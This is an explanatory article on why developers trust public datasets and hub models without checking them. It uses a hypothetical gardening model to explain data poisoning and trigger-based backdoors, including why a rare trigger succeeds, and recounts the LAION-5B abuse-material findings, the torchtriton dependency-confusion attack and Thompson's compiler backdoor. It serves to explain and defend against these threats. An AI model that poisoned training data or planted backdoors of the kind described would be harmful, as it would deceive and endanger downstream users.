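# Default trust in public datasets and models: why it exists and how it can be exploited

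## What downstream users download and what they take on trust

Default trust in public datasets and models is the habit of building on other people's published data and trained models without first checking them. It is common throughout machine learning, in which programs learn tasks from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Collecting examples takes a lot of work and training a large model is expensive, so many developers start with someone else's data or model. Anyone who trains on, adapts or deploys a dataset or model that others published is a downstream user.

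Much of this traffic passes through model hubs, sites where anyone can publish and download models and datasets. The main one, Hugging Face, held over 3 million models and 1 million datasets in December 2026, according to its *Hub documentation*. Users added about 2 million repositories in the first ten months of that year, according to the company's autumn figures, as reported in Chinese by 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). A repository is a folder of files with a recorded history, and it usually includes the publisher's description, called a model card or dataset card. Any member can publish a repository, and visitors can download most models without an account, according to Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*.

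### From a web page to an application

Suppose a retired schoolteacher keeps a web page about growing tomatoes. A crawler, a program that visits pages automatically, copies the text. The people who run the crawl, or another team using its output, remove menus, adverts, duplicates and junk, then publish the rest as a public dataset. The teacher has no part in this and will probably never hear of it. Someone who downloads the dataset gets very large text files and a dataset card. Many image collections provide only a list of web addresses and captions, so the user has to fetch the pictures.

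Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, treat every crawled web page as a dependency that can change without notice. If the owner rewrites the page or sells the address, the next crawl collects the new text, and downstream users won't know unless the collectors recorded the page's contents when they copied it.

A laboratory then downloads the dataset and uses it for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In pretraining, a language model predicts the next word or part of a word in a text, and the training program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make what actually comes next more likely. There are often billions of these numbers, called weights, and they determine what the model does. The tomato page supplies perhaps a thousand words among trillions. Most laboratories then train the model further to turn it into an assistant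 or agent, a stage called post-training, and upload the resulting weights to a hub.

People who download a model usually can't see the data it was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open source, asks for. Someone who has only the weights has no practical way to trace them back to a particular page in the training data.

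A garden-supply company now takes the weights and fine-tunes them, continuing their training on a few thousand of its own questions and answers. The result is a derived model, which is any model made from existing ones by fine-tuning, merging several into one, compression, or training on their outputs. The hub holds more than 170,000 models derived from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, according to 凤凰网. Links between models can outnumber the models themselves because a merged model has several parents. The July 2025 snapshot behind *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) contains about 3.02 million recorded parent-child links among 1.86 million models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that models fine-tuned on worked examples accounted for 21% of downloads, models with further pretraining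 for 16%, and compressed models for 4%. At least 7% of downloads were of models derived in two or more rounds.

In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced model family trees across the same hub and found that related models clearly resembled each other, though two children of one parent tended to resemble each other more than either resembled the parent. They compared metadata and model cards, so the result is at best suggestive about how much hidden behaviour passes from parent to child.

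Next, a hobbyist compresses the company's model so that it fits on a laptop. The usual method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer digits. The person who does this often has no connection to the original publisher. Hugging Face's spring report on the hub (2026) describes individuals and small groups who compress, adapt and redistribute other people's base models. It says independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. A later Hugging Face report, quoted by Constellation Research, ranks Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-tune builds, third as a source of derived models. Qwen's own team published only 54 of the 28,531 conversions of its models into one popular compressed format, if the figures in The AI Wire's second-hand summary, *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), are right. The hub also has no single standard marker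 for compressed copies, so *Learning From the Best* (2026) had to search model names and tags for terms such as "4bit".

Finally, a developer downloads the hobbyist's copy and uses it to answer questions in a gardening app's chat window. The developer has a file, a name and what the hobbyist wrote on the card, while the app's customers see only the answers. There are four parties between the teacher and the developer (the dataset team, the laboratory, the company and the hobbyist), and the developer may never have dealt with any of them.

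### Poisoned data and backdoors

Training rewards a model for reproducing patterns in its examples, regardless of who put them there. In data poisoning, an attacker exploits this by adding examples to the training data so that the trained model misbehaves in ways the attacker wants. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and partner agencies in other countries list two broad effects in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*. A poisoned model may become worse or more biased, or it may respond abnormally to one specific feature of its input.

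A model of the latter kind has a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. Suppose someone at the garden-supply company adds a few hundred examples to the fine-tuning data. In each, the question contains the phrase "blue wheelbarrow" and the answer recommends marigolds, regardless of what was asked. The other examples are normal. If the training works, the model gives sound advice on blight and pruning but recommends marigolds when a customer mentions a blue wheelbarrow. A tester who does not know the phrase could ask a thousand questions and see nothing wrong.

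Poisoning and backdoors overlap but are not the same. Poisoned data may only make a model inaccurate, without creating a trigger, and someone with access to the weights can install a backdoor by editing them directly.

### Five claims in one download

A developer who downloads the gardening model and runs it without checks has accepted five claims, whether or not any of them came to mind:

- integrity: the files are those the publisher released;
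- content: the data contain nothing planted;
- behaviour: the model does only what its description says;
- origin: the named publisher made it;
- safe opening: loading the files does no harm.

Any one of these can be false while the other four are true, so checking one often gives weak evidence about the rest.

Integrity can fail by accident. For example, a university might keep its own copy of a public dataset to spare its staff a long download, and a disk fault might destroy a tenth of the rows. The copy would no longer match what the publisher released, but nobody would have planted malicious data, the data would still have come from the named publisher, the files would be safe to open, and a model trained on the remaining rows might well work as described. The usual safeguard is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. The staff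 can compare the hash of their copy with the publisher's.

The same comparison does not verify the content. If a stranger slips false statements into web pages before the dataset team collects them, the team publishes the poisoned text in good faith and every later copy matches the official fingerprint. New Zealand's NCSC and its partners warn that hashes and digital signatures verify data against the source but do not detect changes made before publication. A model trained on the data may still behave as expected, because the planted passages can be too few or too weak to affect it.

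A model trained on clean data can still have a backdoor, because the publisher can alter the weights by hand after training. This is possible even when the user's copy matches the release, the publisher is who the page says, and the file format is harmless. Cesarano and Monperrus note that an engineer can work out what a script or configuration file does by reading it, but nobody can infer the behaviour of trained weights by inspection alone. They add that a matching hash does not show whether the weights came from the training procedure the publisher describes.

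A model can work as described and still come from someone other than its apparent maker. Suppose the hobbyist makes a decent gardening model and uploads it from an account whose name suggests a famous laboratory. The files arrive as the account released them and do what the card promises, but the laboratory had nothing to do with them. The hub's records of which models were fine-tuned from which would not necessarily expose the hobbyist. According to *modelDNA* (2026), which proposes a way of testing parentage from the weights themselves, these records are "almost entirely on the honor system", and more than 60% of models on the hub document no parent.

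Users trust that a downloaded model file is safe to open on their computers. Some file formats can store program instructions alongside the model's weights, and the computer executes them when it loads the file. Suppose malware on an honest publisher's machine inserts such instructions while the publisher is saving a model. Anyone who loads the file then runs the attacker's code, even though the publisher really did make and release the model, the data are clean and the model answers as described. A backdoored model can also come in a file that is safe to open, which probably misleads more people. A virus scanner can correctly pass such a file because it contains no malicious code. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, a 2026 survey of web security, distinguishes ordinary attacks on web software suppliers, which insert executable malware, from poisoned data and backdoored weights, which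 change the behaviour of the model itself.

The five claims are logically separate, but less so in practice. People who borrow a famous name often do it to deliver something harmful, so a false origin is a fair reason to suspect the files. A true origin is a much weaker reason to trust them, because it rules out an impostor but not a publisher who was careless, deceived or dishonest.

### Accidents and attackers

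A claim about a dataset or model can be false by accident. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, reserve the word "attack" for an intentional act by an adversary, and define a vulnerability as a weakness that an adversary may exploit or that somebody may trigger by accident. New Zealand's NCSC and its partners likewise distinguish low-quality and biased data from data poisoning. Cesarano and Monperrus describe how a minor change can accidentally alter a dataset. When an engineer changes how often the collection software retries a failed request, the make-up of the dataset shifts, even though the sources and training code stay the same.

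The distinction between accidental and deliberate flaws matters mainly for testing. Nobody chooses the effects of an accident, so they tend to scatter across ordinary use, where ordinary tests have some chance of catching them. An attacker can choose an effect that the usual tests will miss, such as behaviour that appears only when the input contains a phrase like "blue wheelbarrow".

An attacker's options depend largely on what they control. Someone who controls a web page can write anything on it, but cannot determine whether a crawler visits, whether the dataset team's filters keep the text, or which laboratory trains on it. They can attack a dataset's content directly, but a model's behaviour only through that content. If the dataset is a list of web addresses, they can also break its integrity, because each user downloads the pages afresh and the owner can change a page after the dataset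 is published.

Controlling a dataset entry gives a person more precise influence over a model. A volunteer who contributes to a shared dataset, or a paid worker who labels examples for one, may be able to set both the question and the answer that the model will learn from, without directly changing its weights.

Anyone who controls a hub account can replace the weights, the model card and any accompanying code, so they can change how the model behaves or make its files unsafe to open. If attackers use their own account, they may give it a name that imitates a trusted publisher's. If they steal a publisher's account, their files appear under the publisher's real name, and users can't tell from the page that the files have been altered and didn't come from the publisher.

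An attacker who controls a training run has the most power over a model's behaviour. They decide which examples go in and how often, and can confirm that a backdoor works before releasing the model. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, who also sort adversaries by access, list insiders separately from people who supply data, fine-tuned updates or tampered files, and note that one adversary may hold several of these positions in turn. The most obvious insider is an employee or contractor of a large laboratory, but the garden-supply company also controlled a training run, as does every hub member who fine-tunes a model and uploads the result. For the people who download that model, its maker has an insider's control without having had to break into anything.

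## Why users accept public datasets and models without checking them

The developer who puts the hobbyist's gardening model into an app usually has some reason to trust it. The model belongs to a well-known family, its published test scores are good, thousands of people have downloaded it, and the hub shows no warning. These are mostly reasons to expect the model to work, and are much weaker evidence that nobody has tampered with it.

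### The cost of starting from scratch

Training a large model takes computing power that most developers don't have. For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 people who publish and reuse models on the hub. Three said they reused models because they lacked the computing resources to do otherwise. The study is partly out of date, since the hub held about 63,000 models when the team copied it in August 2022, roughly a fiftieth of today's number.

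People download models because training their own is expensive, but that doesn't justify trusting what they download. Those who can't afford to train a model also can't afford the most direct check, which is to repeat the publisher's training and compare the results. Attempts to reproduce results can also fail for reasons other than cost. Two of the twelve interviewees had sometimes followed a publisher's steps with the same models, data and even hardware, and still could not reproduce the published results. Ten complained of missing details, such as which datasets the publisher had used.

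A dataset can cost little to collect but take a long time to inspect. LAION-5B is a link-list dataset, a public list of 5.8 billion web addresses of images, each with a caption. *LAION Roars* reports that volunteers assembled it for roughly $10,000. Knowing Machines, a project that examined the dataset, calculated that one person looking at each image for one second would need 781 years of full-time work. Software is far faster, but it finds only what it was built to find. Whether a check is worth doing depends on the check and on how the user plans to use the data.

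### The publisher's name

The people Jiang and colleagues interviewed commonly chose models from leading technology companies such as Google and Meta. One reason they gave was that these companies' datasets are "carefully cleaned".

The belief that a large company has cleaned its data is understandable, since the company has staff to do the work and a reputation to lose. But the belief is hard to confirm from outside, because even notable open releases rarely come with a full description of their training data. Cleaning is also usually narrower than the interviewees may have assumed. Dataset teams mostly remove clutter and, in image collections, much of the pornography, so even a very thorough cleaning could miss a false statement planted in a well-written page about tomatoes.

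Alibaba's reputation may be a reason to trust the Qwen models that Alibaba trained, but it is no evidence that another company fine-tuned one of them carefully. Users also need to know that a publisher is who it claims to be. Jiang and colleagues found that in August 2022 only 199 of the 6,243 organisations on the hub (3.19%) had verified their identity by showing that they controlled a web domain. Users had little more than the name on the page to identify the rest.

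### What users say they look for

A more recent survey looks more broadly at how people choose models. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) questioned 50 producers, who publish language models on Hugging Face, and 95 consumers, who use such models in applications on GitHub, the code-sharing site. Respondents rated how much each of ten kinds of information mattered when they selected a model. The table gives the share of each group who rated an item critical, the highest of five grades.

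| Information | Producers | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 51.2% | 40.3% |
| Which base model it derives from | 48.8% | 25.0% |
| Licence | 48.8% | 34.7% |
| Documentation | 47.5% | 37.5% |
| Task label | 31.7% | 19.4% |
| Benchmark results | 22.0% | 26.4% |
| Download or usage statistics | 22.0% | 13.9% |
| Example code | 9.8% | 22.2% |
| Known organisation | 9.8% | 12.5% |
| Likes and other popularity signals | 2.4% | 8.3% |

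Size comes first for both groups, presumably because it determines whether the model will run on their machines. Nothing on the list is a check for tampering. The closest item is disclosure of the base model, which is normally the publisher's own statement.

Popularity's low rank is surprising because almost everyone in the earlier interviews stressed it, and most used it to pick a model, taking it as a sign that the community trusted the model. The two studies used different questions and participants, so opinion may not have changed much. Respondents may also underrate popularity's influence on them. Someone who starts from a list sorted by downloads has already relied on popularity before rating anything.

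Respondents also rated reputation low as a reason for choosing a model. Yet when Ajibode and colleagues asked respondents how they verified the base model they used, 48.0% of producers and 24.2% of consumers said they relied on the organisation's reputation. More used the hub's own tags and model cards (60.0% and 40.0%) or academic publications (56.0% and 34.7%). Only 24.0% of producers and 14.7% of consumers audited the model by hand or inspected its weights. So reputation seems to matter more as a substitute for checking a model than as a reason for choosing it.

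Respondents also picked the three risks of reuse that concerned them most. Consumers most often chose performance that falls short of the publisher's claims (42.1%), poor documentation (31.6%) and results that nobody can reproduce (25.3%). Producers most often chose hidden bias, disappointing performance and problems with the training data (32.0% each). Fewer respondents chose security vulnerabilities in the weights or code (22.0% of producers and 18.9% of consumers). Because respondents could choose only three risks, it is hard to tell how much the rest worried about security, but most were more concerned about other risks.

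Only 27.9% of producers and 31.4% of consumers had traced a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. In the gardening example, this means most developers would trace the hobbyist's compressed copy to the garden-supply company's model, but not to the laboratory.

Ajibode and colleagues attribute the lack of checking to difficulty rather than lack of interest. Their respondents complained that information is scattered across sites (54.0% of producers, 42.1% of consumers) and that creators don't document their base models (40.0% of producers, 45.3% of consumers). Only 22.0% of producers said they fully documented more than four-fifths of the models they released. The most common barrier for producers was lack of time.

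All these percentages are rough. About 7% of the producers and 5% of the consumers the team emailed took part, and the team chose recently active people for the second round of invitations. Some respondents evidently skipped questions, since 27.9% of 50 is not a whole number of people. About a dozen producers had traced ancestry further than one step. People who take 15 minutes to answer questions about model documentation probably care about it more than most, so the true share who trace ancestry may well be lower. People with bad experiences of reuse may also have been keener to reply, which could exaggerate the complaints.

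### Benchmark scores and users' own tests

Users do check some things. The engineers Jiang and colleagues interviewed typically downloaded a few candidate models, fine-tuned them, tested them on their own task and compared the results. One consumer in the later survey described running small experiments, measuring memory use and delays, and switching to a better-documented model if doubts remained.

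This testing is a sensible response to exaggerated claims, which users often encounter. Nine of the twelve interviewees mentioned differences between a model's claimed and actual performance. But a user who suspects a publisher of overstating a score will test the model's competence by running it on ordinary examples, and a model with a backdoor can do well on those.

A benchmark score is an average over the benchmark's questions. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions and only one contains the phrase "blue wheelbarrow", which triggers the backdoor in the gardening model. The model recommends marigolds, gets that question wrong and loses a hundredth of a percentage point. Nobody would notice such a small drop, and most tests would not contain the phrase at all. Jiang and colleagues use the existing name BadNets for models that do well on benchmarks but badly on inputs an attacker has chosen.

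Attackers can run public benchmarks too, and can keep training a model until its score looks right before uploading it. A high score then brings in more users. Benchmarks are still useful, since a careless publisher's broken model will often fail them.

### Wide use and LAION-5B

Users also often assume that if thousands of people use a dataset, someone would have noticed any problems with it. That is true only if some of them look, know what to look for, and tell the others. In the well-documented case of LAION-5B, this took a long time.

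LAION, a non-profit research organisation, released the dataset in March 2022, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Parts of it were used to train Stable Diffusion, a popular series of image generators. In its announcement, LAION called the dataset "uncurated" and warned that harmful content might remain even in a filtered subset. Its leaders had discussed the possibility of child sexual abuse material in their datasets as early as 2021, in public chats cited by 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse Material*.

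The systematic search began in September 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, started it after another researcher noticed worrying keywords in the image descriptions. Thiel mainly compared fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse material. Some fingerprints were cryptographic hashes, which match only identical files, and others came from PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that also finds near-copies. He also searched for images resembling known abuse images and used machine-learning classifiers. The researchers did not view the abuse material, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where it could, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

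Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), published on 20 December 2023, reported 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), of which outside parties had validated 1,008. According to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023), the researchers had examined just over 32 million entries, about half of one per cent of the dataset, and thought the validated count was probably "a significant undercount".

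LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December after hearing of the findings from the press. On 30 August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion pairs of links and captions. LAION (2024) searched for the illegal material by comparing the dataset with about 16 million fingerprints from the Canadian centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, and with others from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 from the Stanford report, and acknowledged that its original filters had missed them.

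LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says many of the links were probably dead by then. The bound covers only material the child-protection organisations knew of in July 2024, because a list of fingerprints can't be used to find an image that nobody has reported. Thiel's classifiers had also found new candidates, which outside parties later verified. The total is therefore uncertain, but no one disputes that the dataset contained illegal images.

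Nobody appears to have planted these images, so the content claim failed by accident. In one respect the images were unusually easy to detect, because organisations already held fingerprints of many of them. Even so, 21 months passed between the release and the report, while developers trained well-known image generators on the data. Someone looking for deliberately misleading captions would have no similar list of known examples to check against.

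LAION defends open datasets on the grounds that anyone can inspect them, and this case partly supports that. Thiel could not have run the same search on a company's private collection. Earlier work by other researchers also helped, including Abeba Birhane's, which Tech Policy Press credits. But the inspection came from a few people who set out to do it, and did not follow from wide use alone. The correction also could not reach everyone, because no central authority held the images and LAION could only urge people who still had the old dataset to delete or clean it.

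NudeNet, a smaller dataset, went unexamined for longer. It contains more than 700,000 images and is used mainly to train software that detects nudity. It had been on the download site Academic Torrents since June 2019 when, in 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found nearly 680 images in it that were known or suspected to show the abuse or exploitation of minors, or were otherwise harmful material involving them. The centre's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that more than 250 academic works had cited the dataset, used it, or used a classifier trained on it.

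That number overstates how many people could have noticed. Of the 50 works the centre reviewed, 13 used the dataset and 29 relied on the classifier or model. A researcher who downloads only the classifier doesn't get the images. The same is true of almost everyone who uses an image generator trained on LAION-5B, so a dataset can be extremely influential even if few people ever open it. Download counts are even less reliable, because publishers or attackers can inflate them.

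### Random errors and chosen ones

People who know that public data are full of mistakes may still use them because models can learn well from messy examples. The abstract of *LAION-5B*, the paper that introduced the dataset, cites image models such as CLIP, which learned from large amounts of noisy image-text pairs without expensive, accurate labels. If a model can learn well despite millions of bad captions, a few hundred more might seem harmless.

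How much damage wrong captions do to a model depends on whether the errors are consistent with one another. A dataset might contain 1,000 photographs of each of 1,000 kinds of plant, with 1% of the captions wrong at random. About 990 of the tomato photographs would be captioned "tomato", and the other ten would be spread over 999 wrong names. Training makes the captions in the data more probable, so the model should learn to give "tomato" a probability of about 99% and every other name next to nothing. The 10,000 wrong captions in the whole dataset would therefore do little damage.

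Now suppose an attacker adds 100 photographs of various plants, each with a blue wheelbarrow in the background and the caption "marigold". These are about 0.01% of the data, a hundredth of the number of random mistakes. But if only five other photographs include a blue wheelbarrow, then 100 of the 105 pictures with one are captioned "marigold", or about 95%. A model that learns to answer "marigold" whenever a picture contains a blue wheelbarrow, whatever the plant, will predict those captions better.

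The attacker would achieve much less by mislabelling 100 photographs of ordinary tomatoes. Of the 1,100 tomato photographs, 990 would still have correct captions, so the model would still learn to label them "tomato". A rare trigger is effective because so few correctly captioned examples contain it. The attack depends on the attacker's share of the examples that contain the trigger, which can be close to 100% even when their share of the whole dataset is tiny.

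In practice, a model may fail to learn such a rare pattern, or may partly lose it later. Still, if a model tolerates 10,000 random errors, that is no evidence that it would tolerate 100 deliberately chosen ones.

### Scan labels and the code that ignores them

Hugging Face scans uploaded files, partly with tools from the security firms Protect AI and JFrog, and displays the results beside each file. Users can easily take the absence of a warning as approval, but the scanners look mainly for code hidden in model files and unsafe operations inside the model, and they don't cover data poisoning. In 2022 the hub's virus scanner had flagged none of the models that Jiang and colleagues examined, but they pointed out that it would miss a BadNet, a model trained to misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger.

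*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) tested the protections that software libraries and hubs offer when a user opens a model. It concluded that automatic scanning can help, but that its coverage is uneven and its results are sometimes misleading. A file without a warning may not have been scanned at all.

Public code also refers to models that scanners have flagged as unsafe. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched public code on GitHub for the names of 16,977 models that Protect AI's database listed as unsafe in January 2026. They found 3,757 of them (22.1%) in 5,040 repositories. Hugging Face users had fine-tuned some of the flagged models into 419 derived models, and 1,239 applications hosted there referred to at least one flagged model.

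One of these, a model that classifies the sentiment of a text, appeared in 449 repositories and 82 hosted applications. Developers had made 24 models from it. Only four of the 24 had moved to a safer file format, and most had not been through the scanner.

Users accept flagged models partly because the warning appears only on the model's page. A program usually fetches the model by name, so the developer may never see the page again after copying that name into the code. Nguyen and colleagues note that nothing alerts the developer when the program loads a flagged model. Stronger checks can also be optional. For example, Hugging Face's library for loading datasets does not by default compare the downloaded files with their expected fingerprints.

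The team then looked at how developers use the flagged models in 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test files. They converted each program into a graph showing how the model's name passes from one operation to the next, and used an algorithm to find the most common patterns. None of these patterns included checking the model's origin or comparing hashes. Some programs tested a condition before loading a model, but the conditions were practical, such as which model the user had selected or whether a copy was already on the disk.

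A flagged model is not necessarily malicious. The labels are automatic and can be wrong, and a file may be flagged because opening it is risky in principle, even if nobody has attacked it. The model with the most references in the study, 976 across 350 repositories, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. A program may also name a model without ever loading it. The search also missed private code and any program that assembles a model's name as it runs, so the counts are better treated as a rough indication of possible exposure than as the number of victims.

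The study found no checks, but its method was designed to find common patterns and could have missed rare checks. The algorithm kept only the 50 most frequent patterns for each software library. If three of the 332 repositories that used Transformers, the library with the most repositories in the sample, had verified a hash, that pattern would probably not have made the list. A company might also examine a model before any programmer writes its name into the code, which would leave no trace on GitHub. The result is good evidence that checks are uncommon in public code at the point where a program loads a model, but it can't show that nobody makes them.

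## How far the comparison with software dependencies holds

Software developers also build on work they haven't read. Most programs rely on packages, bundles of reusable code that other people wrote, and developers have had decades to work out how to check them. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) treats pretrained models as a new kind of dependency, one whose behaviour comes from learned numbers instead of written code. Some of the checks developed for packages work on models too, but others only work if people can read the code.

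### How trust works in software packages

Suppose the developer of a gardening app installs a package that reads weather forecasts, so that the app can warn users about frost. The forecast package is a direct dependency because the developer chose it. If it needs another package to handle time zones, that package is an indirect dependency of the app. The installer fetches both, and the developer may never learn that the time-zone package exists.

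Cesarano and Monperrus traced the dependencies of 48 open-source projects that companies use to build and run AI systems. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, and following these and their own dependencies leads to 11,508 packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the packages add about 309 million, nearly four times as many. Few applications would use all 48 projects, so these figures describe the whole set rather than a typical application.

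Packages usually come from a registry. The main one for Python, the language of most machine-learning software, is the Python Package Index (PyPI), where anyone can publish under an unused name. If a developer gives pip, Python's standard installer, only a package's name, pip fetches the latest stable version, so the same command may fetch different code next month. Developers can prevent this by pinning the version, for example to 1.0.4.

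Pinning the forecast package does not necessarily pin the time-zone package, so many projects also keep a lock file, which lists the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency. It usually includes a hash of each file, and the installer rejects any file that doesn't match its hash. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Did pip 26 close the gap with uv?*, pip gained an experimental command for writing lock files only in April 2025. Other Python tools had offered lock files for years.

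A publisher creates a digital signature for a file with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key approved the file, but not that the code is harmless.

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A compiler translates it into a binary, a file that computers can run but people can hardly read, and users often download only the binary. If a build is reproducible, anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same binary, so outsiders can confirm that a published binary came from the published source. Russ Cox (2023) notes in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* that the time, the folder name or the user's name can end up in the binary, which can make a build impossible to reproduce exactly.

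When someone finds a flaw in a package, its maintainers can publish a notice naming the affected versions and release a corrected version, called a patch. Developers can compare the notice with their lock files to see whether they need the patch.

Many developers skip these checks. Cox writes that "approximately no one" confirms that the binaries of open-source systems match their source code. Still, the checks exist, and one careful person can run them and warn everyone else.

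### The torchtriton package

A December 2022 attack on PyTorch, a widely used software library for training and running models, shows how trust in packages can fail. Besides stable releases, PyTorch publishes "nightly" builds, which contain its newest code. The nightly build for Linux needed a package called torchtriton, which the project kept in its own package index and not on PyPI, the public index for Python packages. Someone registered the unclaimed name on PyPI and uploaded a malicious package under it. According to PyTorch, people who installed the Linux nightly build through pip between 25 and 30 December got the malicious package instead of the real one.

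It contained a program that collected the computer's name, the user's name and the environment variables, which are settings that often include passwords or access keys. The program also read the system's list of user accounts, up to 1,000 files in the user's home folder, and the folder that normally holds keys for logging in to other computers. It sent this data out in encrypted DNS queries, requests that computers normally make to look up internet addresses, but it could not send files of about 100 kilobytes or more.

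The program ran only if the user's code imported the triton package, not on installation. PyTorch did not import triton by default, and its stable releases were unaffected. The security company Wiz (2022) reports that the uploader denied malicious intent and said they had deleted the data. The people whose files the uploader had copied had no obvious way to confirm the deletion.

Nightly users told pip to search PyTorch's index as well as PyPI, and the attack worked because pip treated the two as a single collection. PyTorch says that PyPI took precedence, but pip's documentation says that no index has priority and that pip chooses the best match by version number. Under that rule, pip would choose a stranger's fake package over the real one if it had the same name and a higher version number. Either way, pip did not check which index the PyTorch developers had intended. The documentation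 calls this problem dependency confusion and warns that adding a second index for packages missing from the main one is unsafe.

*PEP 708* (Stufft, 2023) traced the problem to the lack of a single worldwide list of Python package names. Two indexes can use the same name for unrelated packages, but some developers deliberately spread one package across several indexes, so an installer can't assume that a repeated name is an attack. Stufft proposed that indexes and package owners declare which entries belong together, and that installers stop with an error when they find an undeclared duplicate. Users whose lock files already contained the right hashes would be safe because the installer would discard files that don't match.

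The Python community provisionally accepted the proposal, but pip never adopted it. In *Proposal*, Moore (2026) opened the discussion that led to the proposal's rejection after three years. In that discussion, a PyPI administrator reported that package owners had made 880 entries in the new field, but only 13 pointed to another package index. Most of the others linked to the project's source code.

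Some tools have a safer default. The installer uv stops at the first index that contains a package and searches PyPI last. Its documentation, Astral's *Package indexes*, cites torchtriton as an example of what this should prevent. pip's developers also plan to let users rank indexes. A participant in the 2026 discussion objected that each user would then have to configure the order correctly, whereas Stufft's proposal could have protected people who did nothing.

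PyTorch learned of the malicious package on the afternoon of 30 December and published a notice dated the next day. The notice listed the affected dates, the commands for removing the package, the hash of the malicious program and a command to check whether a computer had it. The project withdrew the affected nightly builds, renamed the dependency and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat. Users could then delete the bad package and install a clean build, but any stolen keys would still be unsafe to use.

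### Thompson's compiler

The malicious program in torchtriton was a separate file that anyone could find once they knew to look. In an October 1983 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a flaw that is much harder to find. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains how a compiler can add a backdoor to other programs even though neither its source code nor theirs contains any trace of it. Backdoor here has its older meaning of a hidden way into a computer system.

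Thompson begins with a program that prints its own source code. Such a program usually stores a copy of its text, with a gap where the copy itself belongs, and fills the gap when printing. It can contain any amount of other code and will reproduce that too.

The C compiler is itself written in C, so each version compiles the next. Suppose its programmers want it to recognise \v as a vertical tab, which is character number 11. They write the number 11 into the compiler's source and compile it. The new compiler can translate \v, so they can now replace the 11 in the source with \v and compile again. The number no longer appears in the source, but every later compiler still produces it, because each binary passes it on to the next.

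Thompson then combined the two ideas. He altered the compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would open any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added a second alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiled its own source. He compiled the altered source once, installed the resulting binary, and deleted the alterations from the source. After that, neither program's source showed anything wrong, but compiling the login program still added the secret password, and compiling the compiler still added both alterations.

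Cox asked Thompson for the original code in 2023 and ran it on an emulated 1970s Unix system. The code was only 99 lines long, plus a 20-line script. An unaltered compiler turned the clean compiler source into a file of 10,724 bytes, while the altered compiler produced 12,918 bytes from the same source. Thompson had once got another group to install the altered compiler. A bug made it grow slightly each time it compiled itself, which made the group suspicious.

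Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes a way to check a compiler for hidden code. In the simplest case, the tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler. The resulting compiler should behave like the suspect one, though its binary will differ. The tester then uses this new compiler to compile the same source. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, the result should match its binary exactly, because both were made from the same source by the same translation rules. If the suspect binary contains something that the source does not, the two files will differ, unless an attacker has altered the unrelated compiler in the same way. Wheeler tried the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted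 one and the widely used GCC.

Passing this test shows that the compiler's source accurately describes its binary, so people can look for problems by reading the source. The compiler could still be harmful. The test also requires the original build to be deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output.

### What carries over to models

Thompson's warning applies well to derived models. The garden-supply company could read all of the few thousand examples it used for fine-tuning and find nothing wrong, but its model might still have a backdoor if the laboratory's weights already had one. In the same way, Thompson's clean login source produced a login program that accepted a secret password.

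A flaw can also pass between models through distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) describes backdoors that pass from teacher to student, even through training prompts that the attacker did not anticipate. But *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports that some students learned a backdoor from 150 poisoned examples without any teacher. In those cases, someone inspecting the training data might have found the cause, but no one could have found Thompson's backdoor by inspecting his cleaned-up source.

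Thompson's compiler recreated its backdoor in full every time it compiled itself. A model's weights normally contain no such mechanism, so later training may weaken or remove a learned backdoor.

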